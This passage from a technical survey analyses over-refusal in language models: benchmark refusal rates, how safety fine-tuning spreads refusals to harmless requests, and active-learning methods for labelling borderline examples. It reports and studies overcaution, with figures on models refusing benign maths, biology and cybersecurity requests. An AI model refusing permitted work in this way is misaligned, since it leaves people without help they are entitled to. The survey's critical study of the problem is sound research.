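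The older XSTest results suggest an exception for models with little safety training. If only full refusals count, removing Llama 2's system prompt raised c from −1.14 to −0.44 but d′ only from 2.88 to 3.04. Adding a safety prompt to the Mistral model, which its developer had intentionally left unmoderated, raised d′ from 1.69 to 2.46 and lowered c from 1.57 to 0.08. A system prompt therefore mostly moves an existing boundary, though it can help create one in a model whose training left almost none.

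### Measuring close to the line

Overall rates are a poor measure of erratic behaviour near the boundary. A local test rewords a request without changing its meaning and counts how often the verdict changes. Suppose two models each refuse 5% of benign prompts. The first refuses the same 5% of requests whatever the wording, so two wordings of a request never get different verdicts. The second has an independent 5% chance of refusing each wording, so 9.5% of pairs get different verdicts.

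*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* introduces ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts built by paraphrasing 2,000 benign ones from OR-Bench and two similar collections. The paper compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. It scores how differently the model processes them, using the model's word representations, word probabilities and overall uncertainty. The "confusion rate" is the share of refusals that score at least 0.75.

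Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same share of prompts (4.65% and 4.66%), but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%, or about 204 refusals against 2. These rates exaggerate the difference in stability, because the models' average scores were 0.737 and 0.670 and the cut-off of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's. The score also rises when the wording of the refused prompt and its closest accepted prompt is less alike, so a high score may partly reflect a poor match. A count of flips between refusal and acceptance within each group of paraphrases would be easier to interpret.

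The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that refusals of low-risk paraphrases contradict their neighbours most often. Among paraphrases that shared few words with the original, the confusion rate was similar for risky-looking prompts (27.8%) and safe-looking ones (27.3%). Among safe-looking paraphrases that shared many words, it was 59.4%, which suggests that overlap in wording matters more than apparent risk.

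A tester can measure sharpness more directly by writing versions of one request at increasing severity, running each version many times and plotting the share of refusals. The severity at which the curve crosses 50% estimates m, and the steepness there estimates k. Twenty runs at the midpoint give a standard error of about 11 percentage points in the refusal rate, so most studies, which use only a handful of runs, can't distinguish a steep curve from a moderate one.

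*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is a graded test of this type, but it varies flaws in source material rather than harm. Models answered questions using documents in which the researchers had introduced defects, such as contradictions or missing facts, at three intensities. A model should answer at low intensity and refuse at medium and high intensity, so the intended boundary lies between low and medium. In the single-document version, refusals rose steadily with intensity. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Across models, wrong refusals and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78, a trade-off much like the one in OR-Bench.

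Graded tests of harm need the same design, with a severity scale that people have checked. Gondil's five levels of harm, described earlier, are a start, but he pooled many requests at each level. Pooling can make sharp boundaries look blurred. If a model switches abruptly from complying to refusing in each of 20 subjects, but at severities spread evenly from 40 to 60, the pooled refusal curve rises gradually across that range. A separate curve for each subject would show 20 sharp boundaries, some of them in the wrong place.

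### How recent models score

Developers' own tests now find very little over-refusal. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, while its responses to harmful single-message requests remained mostly harmless. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test requests in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its handling of them. By contrast, Anthropic reported that its June model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious requests on cybersecurity tasks in the company's coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more.

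Gupta and Tanwisuth report d′ values of 4.08 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5. This ranking is weak evidence because each value is based on so few requests. It also penalises a model that responds to harmful requests with safe alternatives instead of explicit refusals.

Scores vary far more on prompts closer to the line. A public leaderboard by appliedscientific, also called RefusalBench but unrelated to the test by Muhamed and colleagues, lists separate rates of strict refusal for three kinds of prompt:

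| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 refused only 0.68% of the benign requests in Anthropic's standard test, so "benign" must cover very different prompts in the two tests. The leaderboard also counts more refusals of dual-use prompts as better, but a biologist with legitimate dual-use questions might disagree.

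Filters outside the model also affect what users experience. Anthropic tuned Claude Fable 5's filters conservatively at launch. They fired in few sessions overall, but far more often in some subjects than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

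Anthropic has since moved this part of the boundary. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but that its cybersecurity filters still deliberately block some benign or borderline uses. Testers therefore need to test the model and its filters together to learn what customers will experience.

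### How measurements mislead

The method of counting refusals can change the result as much as a change of model. Röttger and colleagues labelled GPT-4's XSTest responses by hand, then tried two automatic methods on the same responses. One looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other asked GPT-4 to classify each response. Their published rates give these values:

| How refusals were counted | H | F | d′ | c |
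|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, full refusals only | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.48 | −0.22 |
| By hand, full and partial refusals | 99.5% | 8.4% | 3.95 | −0.60 |
| Stock phrases | 96% | 13.2% | 2.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4 as judge, full refusals only | 88% | 6.4% | 2.70 | 0.17 |

The phrase matcher counted a helpful reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with condolences. Its errors vary between models. Cui and colleagues found that keyword counts differed from GPT-4's classifications by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. That is close enough to compare a model that refuses 10% of prompts with one that refuses 50%, but not to compare two models that each refuse about 1%.

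Language-model judges make other kinds of mistakes. Gupta and Tanwisuth used Llama 3.1 8B to sort responses into six types, and one person checked 105 of the labels. The judge's labels matched 18 of that person's 21 refusal labels, but only 5 of the 27 labels for safe help. It classed most of the other 22 as compliance. Some of these disagreements were the person's mistakes. Still, this judge would be a poor choice for testing a model that had learned to give partial, safe answers.

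Benchmarks also become worse at distinguishing between models as the models improve. By 2024, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's 250 safe questions. Even a model that answers all 250 could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.2%, and the result applies only to questions of that kind. Measured refusal rates are much higher on prompts written to lie near the boundary, such as those in the MORBench test set discussed later. Muhamed and colleagues add that models can memorise a fixed test, and recommend generating new items for each evaluation.

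A subtler error arises when a developer uses the same judge to label both the training data and the test data. Suppose the judge wrongly labels every question about medication overdoses as harmful. The model learns to refuse those questions, and the test counts the refusals as correct. The measured over-refusal rate could then be zero even though the model refuses every worried parent who asks about an overdose.

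Judges can also favour responses from their own model, though not always. When Muhamed and colleagues had models check test items, the models approved 91.0% of their own items on average and 82.1% of other models' items, but Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own. In OR-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Pro helped decide which prompts were safe but still scored poorly, refusing 88% of the hard subset. Using a separate judge for testing removes the most direct source of shared errors, but two models can still make the same mistakes. People therefore need to check a sample of the verdicts, especially on borderline prompts, where they may disagree about the right answer.

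## What training on clearly harmful requests alone does

Meta tested how the amount of safety data affects refusals while developing Llama 2, the open chat models it released in 2023. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. Annotators wrote the safety prompts to draw out bad answers. The experiment did not separately vary the number of harmless requests that look dangerous.

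More safety data made responses to risky prompts much safer, and the average helpfulness score stayed flat. On about 16,000 ordinary prompts, false refusals rose from 1 to 8, or from 0.006% to 0.05%. Meta also tested 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and false refusals rose from 15% to 27%. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed this larger increase.

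Sample responses suggest that refusals spread to more innocent requests as the dose grew. The model wrote jokes for a comedy roast at doses up to 10%, refused but offered milder ones at 25%, and refused without offering any at 50%. It refused to play someone who calls pineapple on pizza an abomination only when the dose reached 100%.

Meta's scoring model may have contributed to this. When a user asked what "sex in a pan" (a dessert) tastes like, the 1% model's answer described a stir-fry, which was wrong but innocent, and scored 0.47 for safety. The 50% model's answer called the question offensive and scored 0.89. Training towards a higher safety score would therefore favour refusal even for a harmless question like this one.

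Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested much smaller amounts of safety data. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of machine-written instructions and answers. To make the safety examples, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn questions from red-teaming data into instructions and write safe replies, most of which were refusals.

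Without safety examples in its training data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the training mixture) made them much less harmful. General benchmark scores barely changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the mixture, the model was excessively cautious on more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The researchers suspected that the training set had too few examples like those in XSTest, but they didn't test this by adding some.

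Newer models show the same pattern. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the same method to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples. The models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refused over 20% of benign prompts that looked dangerous. In the persuasion study by López-Ávila and colleagues, covered later, refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

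*Discern Truth from Falsehood* also offers a reason why the two kinds of refusal rise together. If the model trains on a harmful prompt x paired with a refusal, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how much the same change to the weights affects the model's output on both prompts. K was high between harmful and surface-dangerous prompts and hardly changed during training, so each extra refusal example made the model more likely to refuse both kinds. The measurement used only 25 prompts of each kind and considered only the first word of the reply, though that word largely determines whether the reply is a refusal.

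### Refusal triggers

Harmful requests usually contain a lot of harmless text. For example, a request for help faking a testimonial video with paid actors may include the phrase "Can you help me" and mention creating a video. Fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

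To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for instructions on opening one and retrieving documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten request, they repeated the extraction.

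They then had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three levels. Level 1 kept every person, object and action, level 2 could drop one of them, and level 3 could drop any number. If the harmless parts cause refusals, refusals should become rarer as the rewording moves further from the training request.

The main test used an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, which initially refused only 3.6% of the triggers. After fine-tuning with a weight of 0.2 on harmful examples and 0.8 on benign ones, it refused 71.4% of the triggers, 70.6% of the level 1 versions, 64.3% of level 2 and 45.4% of level 3. Llama 2, trained with a slightly different method, refused 66.9% of the triggers and 31.7% of the level 3 versions. When trained without benign examples, Llama 3 refused every trigger and 96.4% of the level 3 versions, but a model that never sees a request answered in training might refuse almost anything.

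These rewordings are deliberate changes to the request, so they are better evidence than the hidden-state result described earlier, which is only a correlation. They aren't a perfect control, because level 3 versions also tend to be shorter and vaguer.

The proposed remedy is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and use them as the benign training data. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The table below gives the results for Llama 3 on SorryBench, a set of 450 harmful requests, and Koala, a set of ordinary chat requests. The values of d′ and c were calculated from the published refusal rates.

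| Benign training data | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before safety training | 14.3% | 5.0% | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 98.6% | 57.2% | 2.03 | −1.20 |
| 248 trigger-matched examples | 92.1% | 21.1% | 2.21 | −0.30 |
| Triggers reworded to level 2 | 96.5% | 54.6% | 1.70 | −0.97 |
| Triggers reworded to level 3 | 95.8% | 60.3% | 1.46 | −0.99 |

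Compared with Alpaca, the matched examples mostly made the model less cautious. The rise in d′ from 2.03 to 2.21 is well within sampling error. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* states that the remedy brings refusals below the untrained model's level, but its figures for supervised fine-tuning don't support this. On Koala, for instance, the model still refused 21.1% of requests, compared with 5% before safety training.

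After the Alpaca training, Llama 3 refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems and 99.1% of database questions, which are nowhere near any safety boundary. Bianchi and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data and saw no drop in general ability. A shortage of borderline examples is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the way the training balanced the two datasets may have contributed. The 248 matched examples cut the two refusal rates to 1.0% and 5.4%, but part of that improvement may come from avoiding whatever went wrong with Alpaca.

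The same paper's reinforcement learning experiment offers a fairer comparison. It rewarded Llama 3 using a rule that checked whether its responses were harmful. With Alpaca as the benign data, the model refused no maths problems and only 6.7% of Koala requests, but 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The matched examples reduced that to 57.1%. They also cut refusals of 100 harmless JailbreakBench requests, written to mirror its harmful ones, from 67% to 18%. But the model also answered 25.3% of the harmful SorryBench requests, up from 8.2%. The matched examples therefore help with benign requests near the boundary, but much of the benefit comes from making the model more permissive.

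### Missing examples or the wrong feature?

Two explanations fit the dose experiments. On the missing-examples account, the model's estimates of harm are roughly correct, but its training included too few benign requests just below the threshold, so its boundary is too low, as in the earlier one-sided example. On the wrong-feature account, the model refuses based on something that merely accompanies harm in the training data, such as a word, a sentence form or a type of event.

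Both accounts predict that adding refusals will increase over-refusal and that thousands of ordinary benign examples will do little to prevent it. They differ on these points:

- If examples are missing, mistaken refusals should be concentrated among benign requests that really are close to harmful. Rewording a request without changing its harm should make little difference, and the most useful benign training examples should be those closest to the threshold in severity.
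- If the model has learned the wrong feature, it should refuse plainly innocent requests that share the feature and answer harmful ones that lack it. Benign training examples should help when they contain the feature, however innocent they are.

The last two rows of the table are the clearest evidence for the wrong-feature account. Opening a filing cabinet legally is not close to burglary in severity, yet training on answered requests like it reduced over-refusal. Rewording these requests to level 2 left them about as harmless but removed nearly all the benefit on Koala, where refusals rose from 21.1% back to 54.6%. The drop in d′ from 2.21 to 1.70 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The level 2 version of the filing-cabinet request also dropped the word "legally", which if anything makes it more suspicious, yet the models refused level 2 versions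 less often than the original triggers.

The sentence form of harmful training requests also matters. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others to refuse the same content phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, so the boundary they learned was not based on severity alone. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that stock refusal phrasing strengthens such associations between sentence form and refusal, an effect covered in a later section.

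Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. They also computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's hidden states for refused harmful requests and for answered benign ones. Removing that direction from the hidden states cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

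It had less effect on the mistaken refusals. If these refusals came from a single threshold set slightly too low, they should have been the first to disappear, because the benign requests would lie closer to the threshold than the harmful ones. Instead, the wrongly refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task, and the direction separating the two groups differed between tasks. Some of this grouping by task may be an artefact, since every translation request, for example, began with the same sort of instruction. Maskey and colleagues caution that a classifier separating mistaken refusals from correct ones may have picked up differences in wording between their datasets.

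A model can also represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares hidden states at two places in the prompt. Hidden states at the last word of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful. Those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting markers that chat software adds, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

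The researchers then pushed the hidden states of harmless requests in each direction and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing towards "harmful" changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing towards "refuse" generally left the answer at no. These models therefore had information about harm, and they mistakenly refused some requests because their refusals did not match that information.

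Simply adding borderline examples also gave disappointing results in one test. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added XSTest's 250 safe prompts, with helpful answers, to the mixture of 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples. After training on these prompts, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 75% of them, up from 73% without them. Its rate on OR-Bench fell from 72% to 69%. The larger Qwen model improved from 34% to 53% on OR-Bench, while Llama 3 8B stayed at 59%.

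The same 250 prompts worked much better when the researchers used them in an extra stage before refusal training, which pushed apart the model's hidden states for safe and harmful prompts. The small Qwen model then answered 98% of the XSTest prompts and 83% of those in OR-Bench, and its responses to harmful prompts were slightly safer than before. This fits the wrong-feature account, because the borderline prompts helped more when they changed how the model represented requests. But the extra stage also used 500 additional harmful prompts and adjusted more of the model's weights, which could also explain some of the improvement.

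The wrong-feature account explains more of these results, but a model may learn the wrong feature because its training data lacks suitable examples. In the earlier two-cue example, a single answered question about killing a Python process corrected the boundary, even though the question's severity was nowhere near the threshold.

A shortage of training requests near the severity threshold may still cause some of the remaining errors. Even with trigger-matched data, Llama 3 refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and some of those may be close to harmful. None of these studies separated the effect of this shortage from that of the usual cues by training one model on benign requests near the threshold without those cues, and another on the same number of innocent requests with many of them. If the first model improved on hard cases but still refused questions about Python processes,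 and the second did the reverse, a developer would need to collect both kinds of request.

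## Choosing which examples to label

Collecting either kind of request requires human labelling, and a developer can usually pay to label only a small part of a log. Active learning concentrates those labels near the boundary. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts with the easiest case, a threshold on a line. Suppose a developer can rank unlabelled requests by severity but doesn't know the threshold t. If the developer labels requests at random, they need on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε, or about 1,000 labels for an error rate of 0.001.

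Binary search needs about 10 labels. If the threshold t is 0.6, a request at 0.5 is labeled "benign", so every request below it must be benign too. The next request, at 0.75, is labeled "harmful", so every request above it must be harmful. Labeling requests at 0.625 and 0.5625 narrows the range further, and after ten labels it is less than a thousandth of its original width. Ten more labels would narrow it by another factor of a thousand. The developer still needs a pool of about 1,000 requests to search, but most of them never need a label.

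Uncertainty sampling selects the examples for which the current model's predictions are least certain. On a single axis, it works much like binary search. In the earlier one-sided example, the harmful examples started at 0.62 and the learned boundary fell at 0.41 instead of 0.6. If the pool contains requests in that gap, the least certain prediction is for a request at 0.41. Its label is "benign", which moves the boundary to 0.515. Two more labels, at 0.515 and 0.5675, move it to 0.594.

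### When labels are unreliable

Ordinary binary search fails after one wrong label, because it discards the half that contains the threshold and never goes back. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2008) describes a version that tolerates wrong labels by keeping a probability for every possible position of the threshold. Suppose labels are right 90% of the time and a request at 0.5 is labeled "harmful". The threshold now has a 90% chance of lying below 0.5, and the next query is at about 0.28, where the threshold is equally likely to be on either side.

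If every label is right with probability at least ½ + c, a variant of this method has an average error of at most √2 · e^(−nc²/2) after n labels. By that formula, guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.001 takes 91 labels when labels are right 90% of the time and 1,451 when they are right 60% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so asking the same annotator the same question twice wouldn't count as two labels.

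Labels for safety data are probably worst exactly where active learning wants them, since people disagree most about borderline cases. With η(x) again standing for the probability of a "harmful" label at severity x, Castro and Nowak assume that near the threshold, up to constants,

|η(x) − ½| ≈ |x − t|^r

When r is 0, η jumps at the threshold and labels stay informative right up to it. When r is 1, η passes through one half in a straight line. Castro and Nowak think this is the likeliest case in practice, because small errors in measuring x would smooth out any jump. For r above 0, the error in excess of the best possible classifier's shrinks at these rates, ignoring logarithmic factors:

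- random labelling: n^(−(r+1)/(2r+1))
- active learning: n^(−(r+1)/(2r))

When r = 1, these are n^(−2/3) and n^(−1). As r grows, both approach n^(−1/2) and the advantage of active learning disappears, because labels close to the threshold become nearly random.

As in Mammen and Tsybakov's results, placement improves more slowly than the excess error, which is proportional to the boundary's distance from t raised to the power r + 1. The rates imply roughly the following costs for bringing the boundary ten times closer to t:

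| Labels near the threshold | Random labelling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 times as many labels | 3 or 4 more labels |
| r = 1 | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as many |
| r = 2 | 100,000 times as many | 10,000 times as many |

Active learning still helps a lot when labels are noisy, but ten labels are no longer enough. A developer who can collect only a few hundred labels may gain more by making borderline labels more reliable than by improving how examples are chosen.

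Extra features also reduce the saving, even when every label is right. Castro and Nowak's algorithm for many features draws a grid of parallel lines through the feature space, searches for the boundary along each line, and joins the results. The number of lines grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features and the roughest boundaries they consider, halving the worst-case error takes about 512 times as many labels with active learning and 1,024 times as many with random labelling. For much smoother boundaries, these figures can fall to 8 and 16. Active learning halves the multiplier in both cases, which is useful but much smaller than the saving with a single feature.

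### When the harmful class is hard to find

Binary search works on a severity scale because the harmful requests are all at the top, but in a chatbot's logs they may sit in one narrow band among harmless requests on similar subjects. Dasgupta divides the data into 1/ε separate bands, each holding a share ε of the examples, and supposes that any one of them could be the harmful band. A "benign" label rules out only the band it came from. With 1,000 bands, a learner would have to label examples from about 500 of them for an even chance of finding the harmful one, and no method of choosing examples can avoid this.

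Once the learner has one harmful example, it can search outwards from it for the band's two edges. If the band holds 1% of the requests, finding the first harmful one at random takes about 100 labels on average, and locating both edges to within 0.001 takes about 20 more. If the band holds 0.1%, finding the first harmful request alone takes about 1,000 labels, which eliminates most of the saving in labels.

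Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty at Google when they tried to detect ads that become offensive only next to a particular search query. Offensive pairings were rare, data were scarce and human labels were expensive. Developers can shorten the search by starting from a known harmful example, perhaps from red-teaming or a user's complaint. But this helps only with the borderline region the example came from, and a chatbot's policy may forbid things in dozens of unrelated subjects.

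### The labelling loop

The cycle of selecting, labelling and retraining described earlier needs a seed model to score the first batch, a way to remove near-duplicates and a rule for when to stop.

Labeling a random sample of requests is the simplest way to train a seed model, and the sample represents the traffic. But if 1% of requests are harmful, a sample of 300 will include only about three harmful ones. A general-purpose language model with the written policy in its prompt can act as a seed model without any labels, but its early mistakes then influence which examples people see.

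Three standard scores measure a model's uncertainty about an example. Least confidence picks the example whose most probable class has the lowest probability. Margin picks the one with the smallest difference between its two most probable classes. Entropy picks the one whose probabilities are most evenly spread over all classes. When the only classes are "allow" and "refuse", the three scores rank examples identically, because each depends only on how far the refusal probability is from one half.

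Margin, least confidence and entropy can disagree once there is a third class, such as "answer in part". Suppose a model gives one request probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Margin picks the first request, while least confidence and entropy pick the second. Margin suits a developer who wants to locate the line between two particular responses. Entropy tends to pick requests for which the model spreads its probability across all the classes.

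None of the three will find a mistake that the model makes confidently. In the earlier example with two cues, the maximum-margin boundary ran through the question about killing a Python process, so uncertainty sampling would pick that question immediately. But a network that relied on wording alone would confidently classify the question as harmful, and uncertainty sampling would never pick it. This is a good reason to use part of every batch for random examples, or for examples that another model classifies differently.

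A single ranking can also leave out whole subjects. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) groups a language model's hidden states into clusters and scores each input by its distance from the centre of its cluster. The scores had a different scale in each cluster, and distance separated safe from unsafe inputs almost perfectly in some clusters but not at all in others. To correct for this, the method uses a small number of labels to recalibrate each cluster's scores. A developer could likewise choose a few uncertain examples from each cluster, so that one confusing subject doesn't use up all the labels.

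### Near-duplicates

The most uncertain examples are often near-copies of one another. If a model is unsure about a request for the lethal dose of a common painkiller, it will probably be unsure about fifty rewordings of it, and the fiftieth label will add little. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects a useful, diverse subset of data, with a mathematical guarantee on the subset's quality.

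Grouping similar items and reviewing one from each group takes less labeling. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) removed duplicate ads, clustered the rest, had a language model review one ad per cluster and applied its verdict to the others. This makes sense for large numbers of ordinary ads, but it is risky near a safety boundary. The two examples in a boundary pair can be similar enough to fall in the same cluster, and one of them would then get the wrong label. It is safer to use clusters only to choose which examples to label, without copying those labels to the rest of the cluster.

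### Who labels, and when to stop

Language models can also supply the labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which adapts safety classifiers to a particular deployer's policy, used only GPT-5-Nano to judge what that policy forbids. The model's labels matched existing human labels on 91.9% of examples in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 93.0% in the WildGuardMix dataset.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most examples belong to one class, since two labellers who nearly always write "safe" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

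kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-5-Nano had a kappa of 0.838 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.766 on WildGuardMix, even though its raw agreement was higher on WildGuardMix. Together, the kappas and raw agreement rates imply that chance agreement was about 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 70% on WildGuardMix. Each kappa covers easy and hard examples together, so a judge with an overall kappa of 0.8 could be much worse on the borderline examples that active learning selects.

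Retraining after every label would make the best use of each label, but it would keep annotators waiting and use compute for a training run each time. Batches of about a hundred examples are a reasonable compromise. Developers should decide when to stop labelling by testing the model on labelled examples it hasn't trained on. If those examples also came from uncertainty sampling, they show whether the model is improving on hard cases but not how often it will be wrong in ordinary use, so developers also need a random test sample.

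### Google's ads-safety study

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a loop used in Google's advertising business to find ads that break a policy, such as the one against clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads in production traffic are clickbait. A language model prompted with a description of the policy gives every ad a provisional label. The loop then clusters the "clickbait" and "benign" ads separately and searches for overlaps between the two sets of clusters.

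Within each overlap, the method searches for the model's boundary by picking pairs of ads that are close together but have opposite provisional labels. It sends these pairs to human experts. If there are too many, it prioritizes pairs that cover more of the space, which spreads the labels along the boundary.

Krause and Chang split the expert labels at random into a set for fine-tuning and a set for evaluation. They repeated the loop until the model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other, measured by kappa, or until it stopped improving. In their experiments, the models always stopped improving before they reached that level of agreement, after five or six rounds.

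They tested two small Gemini models on two tasks, one more complex than the other. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The curated training sets had only about 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples, with another 150 to 250 for evaluation. The table gives each model's kappa with the experts.

| Model size | Task | Crowd labels | Curated expert labels |
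|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Simpler | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | More complex | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Simpler | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | More complex | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65%. The smaller one didn't improve, but it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. Even the best score was far below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the simpler task and 0.78 on the more complex one. Krause and Chang add that production systems with larger models have used up to 10,000 times less data without losing quality, but they give no figures for those systems.

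It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing borderline ads, because the experts' labels were also much better than the crowd's. The crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the more complex one. A model that reproduced the crowd's judgements perfectly would have scored about the same as the larger curated model. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably.

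Class balance also changed, from about 5% violations in the crowd-labelled ads to about 40% in the curated ones. The crowd data still had far more violations, roughly 5,000 against fewer than 200, so a shortage of harmful examples can't explain the result, but the ratio might matter. The test ads were also selected in the same way as the curated training ads, so the curated models had trained on the kind of ad that the test contained. The experiment didn't include a model trained on a few hundred expert labels with the same class balance but no preference for close pairs.

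The method can also miss a new type of ad. If the first model labels every ad of that type "benign", none of them will have a close neighbour labelled "clickbait", and the experts may never see one.

### When typical examples are more useful

When only a few examples can be labeled, borderline ones can be the wrong choice. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) compared ways of choosing images to label when each round added an average of one to ten labels per class. Uncertainty sampling and the other established methods did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse.

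Their alternative, TypiClust, selects typical examples. It first learns a representation of the images without labels, then divides them into clusters. It picks one image from each of the largest clusters with no labelled images, choosing the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. TypiClust beat every other method tested when only a few images could be labelled. Picking a random image from each cluster, or typical images without clustering, worked less well.

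At low budgets, the borderline examples themselves are at least part of the problem, even if a model trained on ten labels also can't identify them. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by training a network on the whole labelled dataset and using its margins to choose examples for a new network. The examples with the smallest margins were even worse choices than those picked by ordinary uncertainty sampling.

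Their theory explains why the best choice changes as labels accumulate. Suppose 80% of cases are in an easy region and 20% in a hard one, the error in the easy region falls as e^(−m₁) with m₁ labels there, and a label in the hard region is worth only a tenth as much. With m labels shared out in proportion, the next one reduces the overall error at a rate of

- 0.8 · e^(−0.8m) in the easy region
- 0.02 · e^(−0.02m) in the hard region

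At m = 1, these are about 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy region is the better choice. At m = 10, they are about 0.0003 and 0.016, so the hard region is better by a factor of about 60. The two regions are equal at about 4.7 labels. That number is specific to the toy example and can't be used to estimate real labeling budgets, but Hacohen and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs for a broad class of learners whose error falls fast enough.

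Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found a similar crossover when discarding examples from data that already had labels. In their theory, one linear classifier learns from examples labelled by another. With few examples per parameter, keeping the hardest examples, those closest to the true boundary, gave a higher error than keeping a random selection, and keeping the easiest was best. With many examples per parameter, keeping the hardest was much better than random. An image classifier trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal. They explain that easy examples convey the rough shape of the rule, while hard ones supply detail that a learner can't use until it has learned that shape.

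A small example shows how this could happen with a safety boundary. Suppose each request has a harm score and a length score, but only harm matters, with a threshold of 0.5. A borderline benign request scores 0.48 for harm and 0.2 for length, and a borderline harmful one scores 0.52 and 0.8. The maximum-margin boundary between them is about 86 degrees off from the correct one, so it separates short requests from long ones. If the harm scores were 0.05 and 0.95, with the same length scores, the boundary would be only about 34 degrees off.

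If the two borderline requests have the same length, they differ only in harm, and the boundary points in exactly the right direction. This suggests that carefully matched boundary pairs should be useful even with too few labels for examples chosen one at a time for uncertainty to help. Hacohen and colleagues didn't test matched pairs.

The number of labels at which hard examples become more useful than typical ones depends on the task. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) offers a test, SelectAL, that compares a typical-example strategy and a hard-example strategy with random selection at the current budget to decide which to use. At every budget, two different pairs of strategies led to the same decision, so a developer doesn't need to choose the pair very carefully.

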